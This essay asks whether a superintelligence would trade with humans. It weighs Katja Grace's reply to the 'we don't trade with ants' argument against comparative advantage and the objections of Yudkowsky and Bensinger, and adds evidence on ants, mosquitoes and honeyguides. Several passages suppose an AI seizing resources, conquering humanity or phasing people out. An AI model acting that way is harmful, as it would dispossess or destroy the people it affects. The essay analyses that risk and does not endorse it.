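# Would a superintelligence find humans as useless as humans find ants?

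## The ant argument and Katja Grace's reply

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together, at nearly every task. People who expect somebody to build one often worry that it would not particularly care about humans and would do as it liked with the planet. One hopeful answer from economics is that it might trade with humans. Trade here means a voluntary exchange that each side accepts because it expects to gain. People trade every day with strangers who do not care about them, and it usually goes fine.

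People often argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because "we don't trade with ants". On this argument, humans are far more capable than ants and have never found it worthwhile to trade with them, so a superintelligence would have no reason to trade with humans. In *We don’t trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, asked why humans don't. She answered that ants could do many things people would pay for, but people can't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them.

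### The argument in steps

The rejoinder packs a whole argument into one sentence. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would exceed humans in capability by about as much as humans exceed ants.
2. Humans could therefore do nothing that it could not do better itself.
3. So humans would have nothing to sell it.
4. Whatever humans own, such as land, metal and energy, it could simply take.
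5. So it would ignore humans where they were out of its way and remove them where they were in it.

Grace sums up the attitude behind this as "Why negotiate when you can steal?"

The steps are weaker than they look. A huge overall gap in ability does not imply a gap at every task. People are cleverer than ants, for example, but cannot crawl into a crack in a pipe. Moving from step 2 to step 3 contradicts a standard result in economics. Step 4 is plausible for land and metal but much less so for skill, which nobody can seize and carry away. Step 5 also assumes that nothing else, such as affection, law or fear of retaliation, restrains the stronger party.

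### Earlier ants

Public warnings about AI had used ants for years before this, but to illustrate harm without malice. In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted his answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher had asked how to reconcile Hawking's warnings with the view that software has no motives and no malice. Hawking replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The passage recurs almost word for word in his last writings, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

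Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, used the ant comparison in his June 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). According to Digitalcast's transcript, he said that people don't hate ants and even step over them on the sidewalk. But when people want to put up a building, he said, they "annihilate them without a qualm".

Both men were talking about indifference. Hawking's engineers would build the dam whether or not the ants could do odd jobs for them, because the engineers care about the dam and hardly at all about the ants. In the same session, Hawking made two other points that could support steps 1 and 4. He told one questioner that self-improving machines might eventually exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails, and another that a very intelligent AI would probably seek more resources whatever its goal, at the expense of the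 humans who had them. He did not claim that humans would have nothing to offer.

The hope of trade is a response to this indifference. Even if an AI doesn't care about people, their usefulness could give it a reason to treat them well. Those who argue that "we don't trade with ants" are disputing that usefulness. A person can therefore accept everything Hawking said about the anthill and still believe that ants would be worth hiring, which is roughly Grace's view.

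### What Grace argues

Grace first objects to the rejoinder's picture of trade, in which two parties swap objects of fixed value and a strong enough party can always rob the other instead. In most trade, one side has an ability that meets the other's need, and the deal creates new value. Grace argues that ants have such abilities, from cleaning the inside of pipes to driving other insects off crops, and that people can't get these by force. The most people can seize from a colony is its dirt and the tiny bits of human food the ants were eating.

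Grace says nobody hires ants because people cannot tell them what they want done, or get them to see that payment would follow. She allows that the problem may be more than a missing language. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, as well as the memory and stable identity needed to honour a commitment made five minutes earlier. Still, she thinks very little communication would be enough to start trading. If people could convey only that a colony would find a plate of honey in the garden if it left the house at once, both sides would already gain.

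Grace thinks the comparison with AI fails because AI can talk to humans. She considers the objection that a superintelligence's concepts would be so far beyond human ones that it would see conversation as hopeless, but she finds this unlikely because two parties can trade with only a few shared concepts. Telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would accomplish a lot if they could understand it, and the message uses only simple concepts.

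I would be a mistake to treat all of this as a matter of signals, though.

 

If ants fail as employees because they cannot hold a plan in mind or tell when a floor is clean, speaking fluently would not fix the problem. Humans could well have similar limits compared with a superintelligence.

Ants can do many things that humans can't, but Grace concedes that at some point humans will arguably no longer have this advantage over AI. By then, she writes, humans will be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans if ants could communicate. She disputes the timing, though, because AI may become very powerful well before it can do everything humans do, and people might keep a number of niche uses in the meantime.

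In a comment under the post, Rob Bensinger doubted that AI would ever be strong enough to take control yet too weak to benefit from phasing humans out. Another commenter replied that AI currently depends on humans for everything, and that he had yet to hear how it would stop depending on them. Neither offered evidence. Who is right depends on whether AI gains the power to take over before or after it becomes self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand its own hardware, power and supplies without human labour.

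Grace considers a simpler objection to her whole reply: a creature that cannot communicate is useless, so ants are still a fair model of how the powerful treat the useless. She finds this "sort of right", but even a creature with no skills can be useful if it can understand a message, because it can get out of the way instead of having to be killed. She also suspects that ants are useless for such an unusual reason that intuitions about them don't apply well to other cases.

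### Worse at everything and still worth trading with

Even if Grace's concession comes true and AI does everything better than humans, step 3 of the ant argument still does not follow. The reason is comparative advantage, an idea economists trace to David Ricardo two centuries ago.

A party has an absolute advantage in producing something if it needs fewer resources to produce it than another party does. The opportunity cost of using a resource for one thing is the best alternative its owner gives up. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if its opportunity cost is lower than another party's, even if it is worse at producing everything.

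Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, explains this with two imaginary countries that make hotdogs and buns. (Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known pessimists about superintelligence; he thinks the theorem offers humanity no protection, but he sets it out fairly.)

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
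|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But in the 6 hours it takes to make ten hotdogs, Freedonia could have baked 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog. Sylvania could have baked 15 buns in the time it takes to make ten hotdogs, so it gives up only 1.5 buns for each one.

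Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours, and Sylvania needs 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50. If Freedonia instead bakes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, it makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns in 45 hours. Both countries still get 30 of each, and Freedonia saves one hour while Sylvania saves five. They trade at two buns per hotdog here, but any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would leave both better off.

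In *Treasure Island*, Russell Roberts describes the same idea as a choice between catching fish and collecting water to trade for fish. The sensible choice is whichever takes less time. Freedonia can get 15 hotdogs by baking 30 buns to trade for them, which takes 8 hours, while making the hotdogs itself would take 9.

Put a superintelligence in Freedonia's place and humanity in Sylvania's, and "better at everything" no longer implies "nothing to buy".

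However, the example assumes that Sylvania goes on existing whatever Freedonia does, and that Sylvania is free to refuse. Yudkowsky attacks the first of these, "the oversimplifying assumption that everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". Sylvanians have to eat, and they live on land that Freedonia might want. The resources that keep a worker alive and working have other uses, and trade is Freedonia's best option only if it gains more than the best of those uses would. Freedonia gains one hour from the deal. If it could save two hours by driving the Sylvanians out and using their land, trade would be the worse option, though Ricardo's theorem would still be true. Yudkowsky cites horses after the arrival of cars, and Native Americans after the arrival of Europeans, as parties that comparative advantage did not save.

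*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to that passage, accepts these remarks but warns that they could confuse readers about the law of comparative advantage. The warning is fair, because the law compares only trading with not trading and does not cover a third option, conquest.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives rough numbers for that third option. In its example, a person makes cat videos, and an AI that values them could make 500 with the energy the person spends on one. This absolute advantage gives the AI a reason to grab the energy. If the person could make a hundred videos a day and history lasted only that day, the AI would attempt the grab even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. That figure holds only if the AI would lose very little by failing, and an AI that expected to lose more by grabbing than by trading would leave the person alone.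 Comparative advantage therefore leads an AI to trade with people who already have some guarantee against robbery, but it doesn't provide that guarantee.

### Four conditions for trading with ants

One reader answered Grace's post with a list. Trade with ant colonies would work, the reader proposed, if and only if four things were true:

1. Humans could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
2. The colonies kept their bargains.
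3. Humans could find some useful class of tasks that the colonies would do reliably.
4. Humans could not make a better technology that did the same work at a lower resource cost.

In the fourth condition, replacement, "technology" has a broad meaning that includes ants genetically engineered to eat less and accept a smaller share of the gains.

The reader held that this is the condition that fails between humans and a superintelligence, because some technology can use fewer resources to do anything a human does. The reader's example was *The Matrix*, in which machines draw electrical power from human bodies. Having the machines pay people to pedal generators would not fix the plot. The machines can talk to humans, and some humans would pedal faithfully, but there are far more efficient ways to generate electricity. Bensinger similarly wrote that flesh-and-blood humans are the physically best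 infrastructure for only an extremely narrow range of goals.

This is plausible as a claim about what technology can eventually do, though the reader gave little argument for it. It gives little indication of when the replacements would exist, and a superintelligence that had not yet built them might still find humans useful.

The replacement condition is different from step 2 of the ant argument. Step 2 compares the AI with a human at each task, and the hotdog example shows that trade can continue even if the human loses every comparison. The replacement condition concerns the price of a substitute. Suppose Freedonia invents a machine that makes 15 hotdogs for 7 hours of labour, including the labour of building it. Freedonia will no longer trade 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, because the buns take it 8 hours to make. Sylvania can keep the business by cutting its price, but only to 1.5 buns per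 hotdog, since below that it does better to bake its own buns. At that price, Freedonia gets 15 hotdogs for 6 hours of labour. If the machine needs only 5 hours, no price benefits both sides. Pay may become too low to live on long before that point; *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage does not ensure pay above any particular threshold.

Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument using Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. For someone to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77, he must value it at more than $77 and have nowhere cheaper to buy one. The $77 is Arnault's $170 billion multiplied by the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, about 4.5 in ten billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up very little of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight, but humanity would still have to offer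 it something worth more than that light.

The other conditions are also somewhat uncertain. A second reader thought that the first and third probably hold for humans but doubted the second, guessing that between 0.1% and 20% of people would sabotage anyone who ordered them to leave or die. The list also covers only the ants' promises, even though the weaker party has at least as much reason to worry about whether the stronger party will keep its own.

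Every condition in the list can also be checked for horses before and after the engine, wild birds that lead people to honey, Native Americans and European settlers, and chess masters working beside chess programs. The useful comparison is which condition failed in each case and whether the weaker party survived that failure.

### Useful, traded with, spared

Arguments that compare humans to ants tend to conflate whether a superintelligence would find humans useful, whether it would trade with them, and whether it would leave them alive and free.

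People can be useful to someone who doesn't trade with them. *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* treats comparative advantage as a principle for using resources optimally, which applies to giving orders as well as to trading. Someone who ruled several islands and wanted bananas grown would order the people with the greatest comparative advantage in bananas to grow them. A superintelligence that had conquered humanity could assign work to humans in the same way.

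A group that can communicate with another may still use it rather than trade with it, as slave owners did with the people they enslaved. An exchange between two of Grace's readers about ants in a house illustrates the difference. One said that if the ants believe a threat of poison, nobody has to spend anything on poisoning them. The other agreed, but would still consider a counteroffer in which the ants pointed out that killing them would cost $20 and offered to leave for $1. By the definition used here, leaving for $1 is a trade, but leaving under the bare threat is not, because the ants cannot refuse and live. Grace's honey on a plate is a trade, while her "go over there and we won't kill you" looks much more like the threat.

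The ability to trade does not guarantee survival either. In *Comparative advantage and AI*, a forum discussion, one participant observed that people are close to being able to kill every mosquito and might do it even if mosquitoes could trade. The participant thought people were held back mainly by some empathy with nature and animals, and did not expect a superintelligence to have such empathy for humans. Conversely, Harris described people stepping over ants on the sidewalk, sparing them even though the ants provide no service.

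Bensinger thought that humans whom an AI kept only for their work would "inevitably be phased out", and he concluded that nobody should build an AI without concern for human welfare. Grace's conclusion is compatible with his. She suggests that humans may not become useless to AI systems so easily, "even supposing they take all power from humans". People in that world could be useful without being free.

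## Ants: what they could do for people, and why they are not hired

Grace claims that an ant colony's work would be worth more than its wages, and that people go without this work because they can't talk to ants. The first claim holds up fairly well, but the second is only part of the explanation, and the missing part matters for the comparison with AI.

### A cafeteria floor for five dollars

Grace supports her first claim with a rough estimate. An ant eats about 2 mg of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kg, which would cost around $3 if they were paid in sugar. But foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, because they also feed the rest of the colony, so an employer might have to offer more than subsistence to draw them away. She settles on $5 a day for all million ants.

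To estimate what the colony would do for this, she uses meat ants, which take "weeks" to strip the meat from an animal carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg bandicoot (a small Australian marsupial), it moves about 70 g a day. She supposes that the crumbs dropped on a small cafeteria's floor each day weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 g. So a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a person doing light cleaning costs around $35 an hour on average in the United States.

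Grace looked up how much an ant eats (on "a random website"), the weight of the bread roll and the cleaner's rate. She guessed the $5 wage, the three weeks, the size of the carcass and the quantity of crumbs, and says so.

Her last step compares a price per day with a price per hour. At $35 an hour, $5 buys about eight and a half minutes of a person's time. Someone with a broom might need longer than that, but probably not much longer, so the ants' advantage here is small. Grace chose this job as one where ants have the least advantage over people. She expects that people would find the outside of a skyscraper much harder to clean than a floor, while ants would find it about the same.

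The two halves of Grace's estimate also seem to describe different colonies. By her figures, 70 g of food a day would feed only 35,000 ants. If the meat ants were living mainly on the carcass, there were far fewer than a million of them, and their daily sugar would cost about 10 cents instead of $3. The bandicoot's 1.5 kg includes bones, which the ants would leave behind, so the estimate also overstates how much they removed. But that error is much smaller than the first, so ants may well be cheaper than Grace thought.

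But the estimate leaves out the cost of managing the ants. Someone would have to get them to the cafeteria, keep them off the food and get them out before lunch. In a separate online discussion of AI and trade, a commenter who liked the idea of ants clearing up spilled food also worried about hygiene.

Grace's longer list of possible jobs includes checking inside a wall for smoke or a leaking pipe, tunnelling under a garden so nobody has to dig it up, carrying glue to a crack, and sniffing out drugs or explosives. She also includes killing unwanted plants, because lemon ants already kill all the other plants around the one kind of tree they live in.

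These jobs require very different things of an ant. A lemon ant would only have to do what it does anyway, where somebody wanted it done. An ant checking a wall for smoke would have to go where it was sent, recognise what its employer cared about and report back. Grace notes that people already use ants for pest control and in medicines, and neither use requires people to communicate with the ants.

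### Ants in orchards

Farmers have used ants against pests for about 1,700 years. In a review of research on weaver ants, Van Mele (2008) cites a Chinese text from 304 AD as the first written record of people using insect predators, about a century before the date Grace gives. He also cites a 1974 description of very similar methods in northern Burma, where people collected ant nests and sold them to farmers, who put bamboo bridges between their citrus trees for the ants.

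In *The effects of ants on pest control*, Anjos, Tena and colleagues (2022) pooled 52 studies of 17 crops to estimate how much good ants do. Each study compared plants that ants could reach with plants that researchers had kept ants off, usually with a physical or chemical barrier. The pooled results are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average was half a standard deviation higher with ants than without them.

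| Outcome when ants are present | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pests that make no honeydew | −0.52 | −1.03 to −0.005 |
| Pests that make honeydew | +0.60 | +0.21 to +0.99 |
| Natural enemies of pests | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Damage to plants | −0.63 | −1.09 to −0.16 |
| Crop yield | +0.32 | +0.05 to +0.60 |

Honeydew is a sugary liquid that aphids and some other sap-sucking insects excrete. Ants drink it and protect the insects that make it, so those pests do better when ants are around. Ants also eat or drive off other predators that would have helped the farmer. Despite this, the plants suffered less damage overall.

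The yield figure is the least certain. It comes from only ten studies, and Anjos and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published. They removed outliers to correct for this, and the overall effect on yield was one of the few results that depended on that correction. The benefit appeared in crops grown under the shade of other plants, with no clear gain in single-crop fields. Individual farms can do much better than the average. The same paper cites an Australian estimate that replacing insecticides with weaver ants could raise cashew production by 49%.

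A larger analysis supports the finding on plant damage. *The Impact of Ants and Vertebrate Predators on Arthropods and Plants* (Sam, Tahadlova and colleagues, 2026) pooled 486 experiments that kept either ants or insect-eating birds and bats away from plants. Damage to the plants rose by 146% without ants and by 47% without birds and bats. About 70% of the experiments took place in natural landscapes, so the figures may not apply to farms.

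Ants do valuable work for people, but nobody has made an agreement with them. In the Burmese orchards, the farmer paid whoever collected the nest. The ants got a bridge and a tree full of prey, then behaved as weaver ants do anywhere.

One technique closely resembles Grace's plate of honey. When ants are guarding aphids, a grower can put sugar on the ground or on the branches. The ants go to the sugar, other predators return and the aphid colonies shrink. Both the grower and the ants gain, as they would from a trade, but the ants haven't agreed to anything, and the grower depends entirely on them preferring the sugar.

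### Ants that learn the smell of cancer

Researchers have come closer to putting ants to work in the laboratory. In *Ants detect cancer cells through volatile organic compounds* (2022), Piqueret, Bourachot and colleagues trained workers of a common species, *Formica fusca*, one at a time. They put each ant in a small round arena with a drop of sugar solution beside a tube that smelled of cancer cells. After three rounds, the ants were finding the sugar faster. The researchers then took away the sugar, offered each ant the learned smell and a new one, and measured how long it spent near each smell.

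They ran three versions of the experiment:

- Ovarian cancer cells against the liquid the cells grow in, with 36 ants.
- Breast cancer cells against healthy breast cells, with 25 ants trained on the cancer and 22 on the healthy cells.
- Two types of breast cancer against each other, with 25 ants trained on one and 24 on the other.

In all three, the ants spent significantly more time near the smell they had learned. Training took about 30 minutes, compared with 6 to 12 months for a dog.

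Piqueret and colleagues concluded that ants are equivalent to dogs at detection, which goes further than their results. They tested ants from only one population, on cells grown in a laboratory. They measured how long groups of ants lingered on average, which doesn't show how often an ant would classify a given sample correctly. In one of the dog studies they cite, two dogs classified 90.3% of samples correctly after five months and 1,531 training trials.

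A follow-up study tested ants on something nearer to a medical sample, urine from healthy mice and from mice carrying grafted human tumours (Piqueret, Montaudon and colleagues, 2023, *Ants act as olfactory bio-detectors of tumours in patient-derived xenograft mice*). The ants spent about 20% more time near the smell they had learned. But the mice shared a lineage and a diet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *These Ants Were Trained to Sniff Out Cancer*, and human patients vary much more. Piqueret told reporters that "we are far from using them as a daily way to detect cancer", according to the Sun Journal.

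The training matters more to Grace's argument than the medicine does. A person can communicate one simple message to an ant, that a particular smell means food, and the ant will then act on it in a way that is useful to the person. After a single round of training, the researchers could test an ant up to nine times without a reward before it stopped responding.

### Would a shared language be enough?

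Many of Grace's readers liked her list of jobs but doubted her explanation of why nobody offers them to ants. They mainly objected that ants have the bodies for the work but lack the minds. One reader imagined that people could offer a colony 5 kg of sugar to clean the cafeteria floor, and that the colony could accept. The reader asked whether the ants could make a sensible plan, tell when the floor was clean enough, and work out where to put the crumbs if a janitor had moved the bin since yesterday.

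A critic elsewhere made the same point about spying. Even if ants could talk, they couldn't find out whether China was building new submarines, because they don't know what a submarine is.

Another reader suggested imagining an animal with the mind of a dog and the body of an ant colony. People are good at training dogs, and the reader guessed that they could train this animal to do many of the jobs on Grace's list, because the jobs mostly need a rule such as "do this wherever you smell that". The cancer experiments suggest that single ants can learn rules of this kind, at least for smells, but not that a colony could learn to clean a room.

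Grace also doubted that an ant could remember a commitment well enough to keep it even five minutes later. Piqueret, Sandoz and d'Ettorre (2019), in *Ants learn fast and do not forget*, trained ants to link a smell with sugar and tested separate groups after an hour, a day, three days and a week. The ants still preferred the smell after three days, even if they had met it with sugar only once, but the preference was gone after a week.

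An ant can therefore remember something for five minutes. But what it remembers is that a smell goes with sugar, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it could remember owing someone work. The ants were also slow to change what they had learned. Those trained six times still preferred the smell through six tests without sugar, and again a day later. An employer might like ants to keep working after the sugar stops, but bargaining would be hopeless because the employer could never change the terms.

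Some readers argued that people can communicate with ants to some extent. People roughly understand what drives ants' behavior and can reproduce some of their chemical signals. One reader observed that people mostly use this knowledge to trick ants into taking poison for food. If ants ever learned to understand people's offers, they would have good reason to distrust them.

The same reader suspected that better communication is possible but costs too much to work out, and some arithmetic supports this. Training a million ants one by one, at 30 minutes each, would take 500,000 hours and cost $17.5 million at Grace's rate for a cleaner. The ants would forget the lesson within a week, and Grace guesses that their combined labour is worth well over $5 a day. Nobody would train a colony that way. Farmers use bridges and sugar because these affect the whole colony at once, although a bridge can't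 convey an instruction.

These explanations overlap, because ants are hard to instruct largely because they understand so little. If "communication" covers everything an ant needs to grasp a request and carry it out, she is right almost by definition, but her contrast with AI is weaker. An AI's ability to talk to people doesn't show that people could understand and carry out the work it wanted done.

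### Paying ants to leave

Grace's best reply is her example of ants that leave a house to avoid being killed, which they could do without knowing what a clean floor is.

One reader objected that the ants would probably be back in a week, because they can't reason about the future. If so, even the simplest deal also requires them to understand that an agreement still applies tomorrow. Grace's version with the honey has another problem, because feeding ants tends to produce more ants.

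Another reader suggested a real example of trade with ants, from a writer who stayed with a family in Bali. Every day the family put out small platters of rice at the corners of their buildings, and ants carried the rice away. The writer supposed that the rice kept the ants outside, though his hostess had told him more than once that it was for the household spirits. Nobody seems to have checked whether it kept the ants out.

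If the ants instead made the counteroffer described earlier, to leave for less than it would cost to kill them, one reader replied that people would consider them clever enough to blame for coming in and would reject the offer as extortion. The reader compared them to people who settle in a country without permission and, when told to leave or die, answer that killing them would cost $20,000 but they will go for $1,000. Most governments would refuse out of anger, and they would also have a practical reason to refuse, because paying one group to leave encourages the next to arrive.

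The same reader thought that ants living on an empty lot would be different, because they were there before anyone wanted to build on it and people might be willing to pay them to move. But the nest could be worth more to the ants than the builder would save by not exterminating them. No price would then suit both sides, and a builder who cared only about cost would exterminate them. These ants are a closer model for humanity than the ants in the kitchen, because humans, like the ants in Hawking's anthill, would already be living on the land a superintelligence wanted.

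### Blood for mosquitoes

In a separate discussion, one participant made Grace's point using mosquitoes. If people could offer them a supply of stored blood in return for never biting anyone again, the mosquitoes would get a reliable meal, and people would be rid of the bites and of several tropical diseases. Blood from cattle or pigs would do for most species. The participant argued that this trade doesn't happen because mosquitoes can't make agreements, and that the difference in power has nothing to do with it.

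The mosquito example is simpler than the cafeteria one because people would be rewarding the mosquitoes for stopping something, which takes no skill. Nobody could object that they were too stupid for the job, though they would still need to understand the offer and stick to it.

The main reply was that people may soon be able to eradicate mosquitoes, which could be cheaper than feeding them. The participant answered that eradication would be extremely difficult and would harm the environment. Technology may make eradication cheaper, but it may also make stored blood cheaper. Anyone who expects eradication to be the cheaper option needs to explain why its cost would fall faster.

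This answer is correct but incomplete. If both costs halve, the cheaper option is still cheaper. However, people would pay for eradication once and for blood every year. If they discount future costs at 5% a year, a permanent supply of blood costs as much as twenty years' supply bought today, so eradication is cheaper if it costs less than that. The blood might also feed a growing number of mosquitoes, which would raise the yearly cost. Nobody in the discussion estimated the cost of either option, so the example shows that a deal could benefit both sides, but not that it would be people's cheapest choice.

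The participant who favoured eradication also thought that the analogy fails for AI. Mosquitoes could bargain only by offering to stop doing harm. Humans who posed no threat to a superintelligence could not make that offer, though they could still offer to get out of its way.

### Could humans be the ants?

Humans and a superintelligence would share a language from the start, since today's AI systems already learn from human writing. Could humans still be in the ants' position?

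Ants might lack the concepts they would need to work for people. One of Grace's readers expected that clever ants could manage a simple swap, such as wood for sugar, but would make poor employees in a human organisation because they couldn't contribute to meetings or pick up on what their colleagues vaguely wanted from a project. Humans might be similarly limited to simple trades with a superintelligence. The reader's example supports Grace's view that a few shared concepts are enough to begin trading, but it suggests that the trade might be small.

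Supervising workers also takes effort, even when they are capable. Another reader said that he was not supervising ten master's students, and wouldn't do so even if they were all smarter than him. Explaining a task to a person might take a superintelligence more effort than doing it.

An AI might also think much faster than a person. If it thought a thousand times faster, waiting one minute for an answer would be like a person waiting nearly 17 hours. Conversation as people know it would be impossible, but the AI could still trade with people by sending a request, doing other things and coming back to the reply. People exchange letters with much longer delays, and an orchard owner waits months to find out whether the ants have done any good. The delay matters mainly in jobs where the AI has to stop until the human finishes.

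I think these difficulties are real, but they don't put humans in the same position as ants. Unlike ants, people can ask what an instruction means and report that they have failed. They can also plan for next year and understand what they will get in return. A more intelligent partner should also be better at making itself understood. Grace even wonders whether AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with humans, since it could probably work out how to talk to them and ants can do things at a scale that is awkward for everyone else.

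### Which conditions fail

Ants clearly fail the first two of the four conditions for trade described earlier. People can't easily tell them much beyond where food is, and nothing suggests that ants can make or keep a bargain. A common language would solve the first problem, but it would solve the second only if ants could also understand what a promise was.

Whether ants meet the third condition, reliable and useful work, depends on the job. They meet it in shaded orchards, where people want what ants already do, and they may eventually meet it in the laboratory. They don't meet it for any job that somebody would have to describe to them, including work on the cafeteria floor.

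Ants do surprisingly well on the replacement condition. Anjos and colleagues report that some species control pests at least as well as pesticides do, and more cheaply. Nobody can yet build a robot that does what an ant does at an ant's size and price. Piqueret and colleagues describe most electronic noses as prototypes. Ants' advantage in smell may not last, though. *Scent Goes Digital*, a review of how insect proteins could help sensors detect odors, reports that many developers of portable sensors want to copy animals' sense of smell.

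Humans dealing with a superintelligence would be in nearly the opposite position. They could understand an offer, most of them could keep a bargain, and they can do a great deal of work reliably. They would be most likely to fail the replacement condition, which ants often meet for now.

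## Honeyguides, honeybees and dogs: animals people can signal to

Ants are a poor test of Grace's explanation because they lack several things at once. If people fail to trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, then people should have something like trade with animals that do respond to human signals, meaning an exchange that both sides gain from and either can refuse. The honeyguide, a wild bird, comes close to this, but most of the other animals people can signal to are owned by someone.

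### A bird that leads people to honey

Greater honeyguides live in savannah and bushland across most of sub-Saharan Africa, and they are among the few birds that can digest wax. They know where wild bees nest but can rarely get into the nests. People can subdue the bees with smoke and open a hollow tree with an axe, but they have trouble finding the nests.

Gruber (2018), in *Hunters and Guides*, describes how honeyguides and people work together. The bird chatters at a person until the person follows, then flies from tree to tree, coming back if the person falls behind. It goes quiet beside the bees' nest. After the people leave with the honey, it eats the remaining larvae and wax. Researchers in Kenya saw honeyguides inspecting nests repeatedly, and found that the birds usually led people to a nest by a fairly direct route. This counts against one ornithologist's argument in the 1950s that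 the birds came across nests by accident.

The Hadza of northern Tanzania, many of whom live by hunting and gathering, find far more honey with a honeyguide's help. For *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions* (2014), Wood, Pontzer and colleagues went with Hadza men on honey hunts. The men found 0.5 bee nests an hour on their own and 3.3 with a honeyguide. Nests found with the bird held an average of 7,480 kcal, against 1,390 kcal for the others. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 35 times as much food energy per hour. Wood and his colleagues estimated that the Hadza get 8–10% of their diet with honeyguides' help.

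People can also call the bird. Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt, which they learn from their fathers or other elders. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether honeyguides take a specific meaning from this call or only learn from it that a person is nearby. Claire Spottiswoode and two Yao honey-hunters made 72 15-minute walks while playing recordings. The recordings were of the call, an animal, or ordinary human sounds, such as the hunters shouting their own names, according to BBC News' *Wild birds 'come when called' to help hunt honey*.

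A honeyguide led the walkers on 66.7% of the walks with the call, 33% of those with the animal sound and 25% of those with the human sounds. If there were 24 walks with each type of sound, these percentages correspond to 16, 8 and 6 walks. The call also raised the chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%.

These are small numbers, but a second experiment had similar results in two countries. Hadza honey-hunters call honeyguides with a melodic whistle instead of a trill. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Wood reported playing both calls in both countries, along with a honey-hunter calling his own name. They made 77 walks of 15 minutes in Mozambique and 75 walks of 30 minutes in Tanzania, where they expected fewer birds. The table gives the share of walks on which a honeyguide started guiding.

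| Sound played | Tanzania (Hadza) | Mozambique (Yao) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| A man calling his name | 26.1% | 50% |

In each place, the birds responded most to the local call. Each sound faded with distance about equally in both landscapes, so the local call wasn't simply easier to hear. Spottiswoode and Wood conclude that honeyguides learn the signal their human neighbours use. They estimate that a Hadza man who switched to the Yao call would find 1.2 nests an hour instead of 2.8.

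This supports Grace's view that a few shared concepts are enough to start with. The call conveys little more than "I'm looking for bees", and both sides benefit from it.

### Paying the guide

The honeyguide can't make people reward it, and they don't always do so. The Yao lay out cleaned honeycomb for it on a bed of leaves, according to VOA. The Hadza hide, bury or burn the comb because they want the bird to stay hungry and guide them again. Brian Wood, who led the Hadza study, said the birds usually find some scraps anyway.

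Many honey-hunters in Eswatini hold the opposite theory. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 77 people who hunt with the bird. All said they rewarded it, and 43 said they did so to encourage it to guide them again, but interviews can't show which theory is right.

Most of these hunters also believed that a cheated honeyguide would retaliate, usually by leading someone to a snake. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) examined hundreds of encounters in Mozambique, in which honeyguides led people to three snakes and a dead mammal, and concluded that this was probably not punishment. A hunter who leaves wax for the guide may still reward the wrong bird. *Guides and cheats* describes how other honeyguides arrive after the people have gone and eat wax they did not help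 find.

Nobody in this arrangement makes a promise, so it doesn't really meet the second of the four conditions for trade, that bargains are kept. It works because each exchange is over within hours and either side can give up on the other. Promises probably matter more in longer deals, where one side has to do its part long before the other does.

Wild animals that cooperate with people sometimes stop. In *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022) describe how orcas at Twofold Bay in Australia herded whales towards human hunters and shared the kill. After European settlers killed two of the orcas, many of the others left, although the slaughter of the whales was probably another reason. At Moreton Bay, dolphins reportedly stopped helping people fish after settlers deliberately killed one of them.

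### Cheaper ways to get something sweet

Honeyguides are less useful to people who have other sources of sugar. Eliupendo Laltaika, a conservation biologist who sometimes followed honeyguides as a boy herding cattle in Tanzania, has seen fellow Maasai turn to refined sugar and domesticated bees, according to Mongabay's *GPS bird points to the sweet spot* (2022). The Conversation's *Why it's crucial to safeguard the ancient practice of finding wild honey* reports the same trend in other parts of Africa.

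Gruber studied the shift from wild nests to hives in the Adamaoua region of Cameroon, where most honey now comes from hives. Traders increasingly want high-quality honey, and honey from wild nests is usually worse. Since honeyguides stop guiding people who don't follow them, Gruber thinks the partnership may end there.

Van der Wal and colleagues say that the effect of alternatives such as sugar and hives "remains to be quantified", and they also blame the decline on deforestation, schooling and conservation policies that keep people out of parks.

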